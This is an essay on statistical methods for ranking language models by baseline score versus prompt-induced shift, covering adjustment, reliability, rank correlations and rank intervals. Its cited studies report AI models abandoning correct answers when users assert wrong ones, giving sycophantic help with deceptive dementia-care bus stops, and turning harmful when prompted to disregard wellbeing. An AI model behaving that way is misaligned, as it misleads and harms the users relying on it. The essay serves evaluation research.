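A researcher can give either prompt to any model on any run. If the researcher chooses the prompt at random, the average difference in scores between the prompts estimates the intervention's effect on that model, whatever the model's starting score. In a clinical trial, random assignment also makes the groups of patients alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The two statisticians' methods then estimate the same effect, and Tennant and colleagues note that researchers generally prefer adjustment because it is more precise.

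Nobody randomly assigns default scores to models, however. B's higher default score came with B's size, training data and everything else that distinguishes it from C, and any of these could also affect its response to the prompt. The two shifts are experimental results, but they come from models that differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what C would have done if it had started with B's default score.

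Adding items doesn't solve this. *On the level* (Senn, 2018) compares two versions of the dining-hall study. In one, researchers randomly assign two diets to twenty halls and weigh ten students in each. In the other, each diet has only one hall, with 100 students. The number of students is the same, but in the second version researchers can't separate the effect of the diet from the effects of everything else about its hall. Comparing B with C is like the second version, because there is only one model at each default score.

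These data give no good reason to adjust the ranking for the models' default scores. The adjustment would fit a line through the default scores and shifts of all four models, then rank the models by how far their shifts lie above or below it. The 95% interval for the line's slope runs from −0.73 to 0.34, which includes zero, so the shifts may not depend on the default scores at all. The adjustment would change the order from C, D, B, A to C, B, A, D. Model D would fall from second place to last because the line predicts a gain of about 1.5 points for a model that starts so low, and D gained only 1.2.

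### Sycophancy among correct answers

Some studies make the starting point part of what they measure. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models would abandon a correct answer about an image when a user asserted a wrong one. Their 462 questions covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and racial stereotypes. Each model first answered without pressure, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then added a wrong claim in one of five styles, such as a flat statement or an appeal to authority. Language models judged whether the tested model's reasoning yielded to the claim.

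This restriction makes sense because a model that starts with a wrong answer can't be persuaded to abandon a correct one, but it also means that each model's results came from a different set of questions. The researchers therefore recalculated the results using 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly. The table shows how often the models accepted the wrong claim in their reasoning when it came in the same message as the question.

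| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Gave way, all its correct questions | Gave way, 126 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 214 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 251 | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 285 | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 300 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 308 | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between GPT and Claude grew from half a point to ten points. In a second test, the user made the wrong claim only after the model had answered. GPT and Claude swapped places on the shared questions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90.

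Islam and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models handling the shared questions well. The mix of topics also changed. Stereotype questions, on which the models gave way least, made up half of the shared set, compared with 29% to 37% of the questions each model answered correctly. No clock questions remained because Mistral had answered only one correctly. The shared set depends on which models are in the study, and one weak model can remove a whole topic.

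Regression to the mean may also have affected the results, because the researchers kept only the questions a model first answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, and the models got only about 53% to 66% of them right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 out of 100 such questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 65 right, 35 of them by luck. If it were asked again without any pressure, it would get about half of those 35 wrong, which is 27% of the 65. A model that knows 70 answers would get only 9% of its kept questions wrong. The less accurate model would therefore seem easier to sway even if users had no influence on either.

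This matters because the models' ranking by sycophancy in the table is the exact reverse of their ranking by initial accuracy. The judges looked for signs of yielding in the reasoning, which should exclude many chance reversals. Even so, the study would have been stronger if the researchers had kept a question only when the model answered it correctly several times, and had asked the questions again without pressure to see how many answers changed anyway.

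### Calibration at equal accuracy

Matching changed rankings much more often in a study of *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence corresponds to its chance of being right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that common measures of calibration favour accurate models. One of these, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The table uses two invented models to show how the problem can arise.

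| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence when right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Brier score if both were 60% accurate | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The stronger model has the better Brier score because it is wrong less often. But when it is wrong, it is more overconfident than the weaker model, and it would score worse if the two were equally accurate.

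Yang and colleagues tried three ways of making comparisons fairer:

- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- They reweighted the stronger model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. In the invented example, each right answer would count 0.75 times and each wrong answer twice.
- They had both models rate their confidence in the same pool of answers.

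The study compared three pairs of smaller and larger models, and five models with themselves at two levels of reasoning. Using five sets of questions and three ways of measuring confidence gave 120 comparisons. The model with the better raw calibration error stayed ahead under all three adjustments in only 28% of them. Up to 53% of comparisons between model sizes and up to 65% of those between reasoning levels reversed, depending on the measure and the adjustment. Reversals were generally much less common when the two models' accuracy differed by less than ten percentage points.

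These figures partly reflect the number of adjustments, because each one is another chance for the model with the better raw score to fall behind. In 79% of comparisons, the first two adjustments agreed on whether a reversal had occurred, while the third more often gave a different result. Rankings were probably less stable here than in the sycophancy study because accuracy directly affects a calibration score, whereas the sycophancy scores already excluded questions the model first got wrong.

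Each adjustment also changes what the score measures. Keeping only shared outcomes removes the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This left 78% of the questions in the median comparison and only 55% in one. Reweighting assumes that a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers would stay the same if the model became less accurate. Someone who relies on a model's stated confidence still needs the raw score, because they get the model's actual mix of right and wrong answers.

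### When to adjust

A company choosing between models B and C needs each model's default score, its score under the company's prompt, and the unadjusted difference between the two. An adjusted figure would compare the models as if they started from the same score, which the company can't make them do.

Adjustment is more useful for comparing groups of models. Suppose researchers want to know whether models trained to reason at length respond less to flattery than other models do, and the reasoning models also tend to be less sycophantic by default. If both groups cover the same range of default scores, the researchers can compare them at equal default scores after correcting for noise. If the ranges don't overlap, the result depends on extending a fitted line to default scores that one group doesn't have. And if the reasoning training lowered the default scores, adjusting for them leaves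 out part of the training's effect, so researchers who want to know the total effect shouldn't adjust.

Researchers need many more than four models to find out whether responsiveness depends on the default score. With about 29 models, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5, but they would need more if several models came from the same family and behaved alike. They also need separate default runs for each model to remove the effect of noise.

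If models with low default scores were simply easier to move, they would also move further under a prompt that pushes the other way, such as "always agree". Under that prompt, D fell by only 1.0 point and A by 3.2, so the invented data don't fit that explanation, although D also had less room to fall. The steerability score that Samway and colleagues used avoids the coupling problem because it leaves out the default score, and it had no apparent correlation with the default scores.

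The best evidence would come from changing one model's starting point and nothing else about it. Fu and colleagues came close to this with their political personas, which changed the models' starting positions but hardly affected how far users could move them. A similar test of candour could use several reference prompts that give the same model different default scores, then add the same request for candour to each prompt.

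## When rankings change, and how to tell the change from noise

Some nursing homes have installed fictional bus stops, where residents with dementia who keep trying to leave can sit and wait instead. This may calm them and keep them safe, but it also deceives them. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, used five prompts to ask four models about the practice. The first was a neutral request for information. In the last, an experienced ward manager asked for help introducing a bus stop, saying that other homes reported good results and that the team was in favour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 7, giving one point for each criterion met, such as mentioning the deception or suggesting honest alternatives first.

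| Model | Neutral question | Arguments for and against | "Is it true that they work?" | "Would you recommend it?" | "Help me introduce it" | Fall from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

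From highest score to lowest, the order is GPT-5, Mistral, Gemini, Claude on the neutral question and GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Mistral on the last prompt. Claude's score started lowest and fell least. GPT-5's fell the next least, then Gemini's, and Mistral's fell most, taking it from second place to last. Dividing each fall by the most that model's score could have fallen doesn't change the order of the falls.

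Kolb calls GPT-5 the most robust model under pressure, but also writes that Claude showed the smallest sycophancy effect. Both can be true, because GPT-5 had the highest final score and Claude's scores depended least on the prompt. Kolb measured sycophancy with *Spearman's rank correlation* between the prompt's position, from 1 to 5, and the score. This correlation is calculated from ranks instead of values, so it measures how consistently scores fall as the pressure rises, not how far they fall. GPT-5's correlation (−0.68) was slightly stronger than Gemini's (−0.64), although Gemini's score fell further.

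Each average comes from only five answers, all about one scenario, and each level of pressure had only one wording. Claude ranked last on the neutral question by a single point, with a total of 26 across its five answers to Gemini's 27. The rankings also depend on which prompt is used as the reference. The second prompt asked for arguments on both sides, so it could also serve as a neutral reference. Claude no longer starts lowest if that prompt is used, and GPT-5 falls least, with its average dropping by 2.4 points compared with 2.8 for Claude.

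Pressure may not explain the whole fall. The prompts ask for different things, although Kolb presents them as versions of one professional question. A request for help with implementation invites a list of practical steps, which can miss most of the criteria even if the model would raise them in reply to another question. Three of the four models also scored higher when the user asked for a recommendation than when asked whether the bus stops worked, although Kolb classed the first request as stronger pressure.

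Claude also judged its own answers, and no human raters validated the criteria. A constant bias in any judge would shift Claude's scores but not change how far they fell.

### Counting the models that turned harmful

HumaneBench (2025) tests whether chatbots look after their users' wellbeing. *Can AI Be Humane?*, an announcement by the test's developer, Building Humane Technology, describes 800 scenarios, from everyday requests for advice to emotional crises. Answers score between −1 and 1. Each model answers by default, then with a system prompt telling it to put users' wellbeing first, and then with one telling it to disregard their wellbeing.

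Two sources give different figures for the share of models that turned harmful under the last prompt. The announcement gives 71% of 14 models, while ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, a news article from November 2025, gives 67% of 15. Both percentages correspond to ten models. The larger count includes one more model that held up. ForkLog names four such models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1), and the announcement mentions three.

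Neither count shows how the models rank by default score or by shift, because whether a model turns harmful depends on both. If "harmful" means an average below zero, a model that falls from 0.55 to −0.05 counts as harmful, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.05 does not, even though it fell further. The announcement puts every model's default score above 0.5, so on this definition each of the ten must have fallen by more than half a point, but the models that held up may have fallen just as far.

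ForkLog also reports that the models improved by an average of 16% when a prompt told them to prioritise wellbeing. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale with zero in the middle. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 is a gain of about 17%, but if the scale were renumbered to run from 0 to 2, the same rise would be from 1.60 to 1.70, a gain of about 6%. Ranking the models by default score and by shift requires each model's average under all three conditions, in scale points.

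### Why rankings by shift are noisier

Suppose again that each average in the four-model example has a standard error of 0.25. The gap between two default scores uses two averages, so its standard error is √2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.35. The gap between two shifts uses four averages, so its standard error is √4 × 0.25 = 0.50. The gaps between shifts are also smaller than the gaps between default scores.

| Pair | Gap in default score | In standard errors | Gap in shift | In standard errors |
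|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 2.6 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| A and D | 4.0 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B and D | 2.8 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call a difference real. All six gaps in default score are well above that threshold. Among the shifts, only C's lead over A exceeds it, and only barely. Even that lead is doubtful if the researchers looked through all six pairs to find it, because checking more pairs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

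C's lead of 0.4 over D could easily be noise, because the standard error of the gap is 0.50. Cutting that error to 0.20, which would make the lead two standard errors, would take about six times as many runs. Pairing the models' results on the same items can reduce the error, while differences between wordings can add to it.

Psychologists describe this problem in terms of *reliability*, the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences and not from noise. Write $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ for the variances of the models' measured scores under the two prompts, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ for the reliabilities of those scores, and $r$ for the correlation between them. If the errors under the two prompts are independent, the reliability of the shifts is

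$$\rho_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\sigma_0^2\rho_0 + \sigma_1^2\rho_1 - 2r\sigma_0\sigma_1}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 - 2r\sigma_0\sigma_1}$$

The denominator is the variance of the measured shifts, and the numerator is the part of that variance left after removing the noise. In the example, the default scores have a variance of 3.00 and a reliability of 0.98. The scores under the candour prompt have a variance of 2.02 and a reliability of 0.97, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.98. The measured shifts have a variance of 0.209, of which 0.084 is real, so their reliability is only 0.40. The true differences between the models were nearly the same under both prompts, so subtraction removed most of them but kept the noise from both sets of scores.

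In 1970, Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby objected to difference scores, partly because they are often unreliable, and advised researchers to rephrase most questions about change to avoid needing them. David Rogosa and John Willett replied in 1983 that subtraction doesn't make scores unreliable by itself. Difference scores are unreliable when everyone changes by about the same amount, because there is little true difference to detect, but they can be reliable when people differ widely in how much they change.

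Shifts can also have low reliability when each one is measured precisely. If the candour prompt raised every model's score by exactly one point, the reliability of the shifts would be zero, however precisely the researchers had measured them. The researchers could still report the average effect with confidence, but they couldn't rank the models by the size of their shifts.

The dementia study supports Rogosa and Willett. The four falls in score have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, twice that of the scores on the neutral question. If repeated answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the falls have a reliability of 0.85 and the neutral scores 0.69. So ranking these models by change could be more reliable than ranking them by default score, at least for this scenario and these wordings.

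### How ranks can exaggerate small changes

A common way to compare two rankings is *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs of models that are in the same order in both:

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{same}} - N_{\text{opposite}}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, and the denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Of the six pairs among the four invented models, only C and D have the same order by default score and by shift, so tau is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

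Noise alone can lower tau. Suppose the four models' measured shifts were exactly right, and two teams each repeated the experiment with the same prompts and a standard error of 0.25 for each average. The teams' rankings by shift would have an average tau of only about 0.52, while their rankings by default score would almost always agree. A tau of 0.5 between rankings from two different prompts therefore means little unless we know the tau between repeated runs of the same prompt.

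A model can also move many places in a ranking when its score barely changes. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 39 models for the German public sector. To see how much the prompt mattered, they had 15 of the models summarize 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts, ranging from a generic instruction to a detailed description of the summary's structure. They scored each summary on three measures and averaged the three into an overall score.

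A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Even so, at least one model moved seven places in the ranking. The largest move was ten places, on BERTScore F1, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference text. The prompt effect was relatively larger on that measure, where the average score rose by 0.028 between the generic and the detailed prompt, or 23% of the spread between models.

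The 15 models' scores span 0.242 points, so neighbours are 0.017 apart on average, and closer than that in the middle of the ranking. A model there can pass several others with a tiny gain. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

Dalerci and colleagues describe the effect of more specific prompts as a general rise in scores, not a difference in how models respond. This fits the averages, but an equal rise for all models couldn't have changed their order. The changes in rank must come from small differences in how much each model's score shifted, from noise, or from both. For the overall score, the average tau between prompts was 0.68, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models swapped places from one prompt to another.

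Models can also move many places between two highly correlated rankings. When Dalerci and colleagues ranked all 39 models on summarization using only public datasets, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, yet 12 models moved by five places or more. Many places in the full ranking were already uncertain, since the researchers could statistically distinguish only 18% of neighbouring pairs for summarization and 5% for question answering. They recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

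### Stable and unstable rankings in one study

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions to the judge instead of the prompts to the tested models. They wrote five versions of each judging prompt, which human annotators mostly rated as asking for the same task. A language model scored four models' answers under each version, using three batches of 100 examples per task.

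| Task | Average tau between wordings | Comparisons in which a model's rank changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of replies in everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Quality of replies in dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 10% |
| Dialogue quality on Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers to SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43% |

On SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the prompt's wording, and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked anywhere from first to last. The order never changed in everyday dialogue.

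The ranking was most stable on dialogue, but individual scores there seem to have been less consistent than on tasks judged for correctness. Subasic and colleagues measured how well scores under different wordings agreed, using *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all the datasets and judging models, kappa averaged 0.28 for the prompt that rated the general quality of replies and 0.47 for the one that rated correctness.

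A ranking depends on how far apart the models are as well as on how consistent the scores are. A model that is far ahead stays first even if the judge is erratic, while two nearly equal models can change places after a small change in their scores. A tau of 0.18 might mean that the wording badly distorted the scores, or that the four models were almost equally good at the task. Readers need the scores themselves to tell which.

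### Intervals for ranks

To show how uncertain a rank is, researchers often use the *bootstrap*, the resampling of items that Huang, Fu and Ren used for SyPS. They rank the models again in each new sample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be too narrow when models are equally good. If two models are truly tied for first place, a correct interval for either should include both first and second. But one of them will score higher in the sample by luck, and because the bootstrap resamples from the same data, that lead tends to reappear in the resamples. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them.

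Neuhof and Benjamini instead build the intervals from comparisons between pairs of models:

1. Compare the model with each of the others on the same items, testing separately whether it is better and whether it is worse.
2. Correct for the number of comparisons with *Holm's procedure*. The smallest p-value must be below the chosen threshold divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest below the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails.
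3. Count the results. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

Their intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties. The table shows the method's results for the four invented models, with their errors treated as independent and a threshold of 2.5% in each direction.

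| Model | Interval for rank by default score | Interval for rank by shift | Interval for rank by shift, with half the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

With the original standard error of 0.25, each model has only one possible place in the ranking by default score, but any model could be in any place in the ranking by shift, because even C's lead over A isn't statistically significant after the correction. Halving the standard error, which takes four times as many runs, narrows A's possible places in the ranking by shift to fourth and C's to first or second. B's interval still includes fourth place, even though that is A's only possible place, because the method corrects each model's comparisons separately.

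Neuhof and Benjamini also combine the intervals from many tasks into one that predicts a model's rank on a new task. Researchers could treat each wording as a task and predict a model's rank under a new wording, provided the wordings are a random sample of those they care about. If they allow a 5% error for the ranks under each wording and another 5% for the choice of wordings, they would have to test the models under at least 39 wordings, because with fewer, every interval would cover all the ranks.

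### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists often need to know whether one patient has really improved or has just had a good day. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed an index for this purpose, which divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error of that change:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2 + \text{SE}_1^2}}$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the scores before and after treatment. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the change is larger than measurement error would usually produce. In clinical work, the standard error normally comes from the test's reliability. For a language model, researchers can estimate it from repeated runs.

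In the four-model example, the index is 1.4 for A, 2.8 for B, 4.5 for C and 3.4 for D. The candour prompt reliably changed every model except A. But the index compares each change with zero, not with another model's change, so it can't support a ranking. Although B passes the threshold and A doesn't, their shifts differ by only one standard error.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used the index to compare two successive versions of Qwen, giving each the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times and calculating the index for every question. The newer version's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher. By the index, it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, so the overall gain was the net result of much larger changes in both directions. On law questions, it got worse more often than it improved, and its higher average would therefore have been a poor reason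 to choose it for legal work, at least on this test.

Cacioli used a single standard error for all the questions, which makes the index too lenient for some of them. On most questions, both versions were always right or always wrong, and this lowered the average error. As a result, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as a reliable change. Two versions that each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would differ by at least that much about half the time. The problem probably affected only a minority of the Qwen results, because the median change among the flagged questions was nine answers out of ten. Still, a researcher who applies the index to a set of models should use each model's own standard error.

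### Evidence for a reversal

To claim that two models changed places, a researcher has to show that one led under the first prompt and the other led under the second, each by more than noise would explain. A significant difference between the two models' score changes isn't enough, because the gap between them may only have narrowed or widened.

In the dementia study, Mistral led Claude by 0.8 points on the neutral question and trailed it by 3.0 on the last prompt. If repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lead is only 1.3 standard errors, while the later gap is nearly five. The scores are therefore good evidence that Mistral did worse than Claude on the last prompt and that its score fell further than Claude's, but not that Mistral was ahead on the neutral question.

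Showing that models rank differently by default score than by shift requires the same kind of evidence. In at least one pair, one model must have a clearly higher default score and the other a clearly larger shift. In the invented example, A and C come closest to meeting this requirement. A's lead in default score is beyond doubt, but C's lead in shift is convincing only if the researchers planned to compare the two before seeing the results.

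A report that claims either kind of change should include:

- each model's average under every prompt, with its standard error and the number of items, wordings and runs behind it;
- the number of pairs that the researchers compared, and how they corrected for it;
- the rank correlation between repeated runs of the same prompt, next to the correlation between different prompts;
- the results with other wordings and another judge.

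Some benchmarks already do part of this. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes repeated judging, bootstrap resampling and checks on how much the results depend on the weight given to each measure. A University of Basel leaderboard puts an "approximately equal" sign beside models that are within sampling error of the first in their group.
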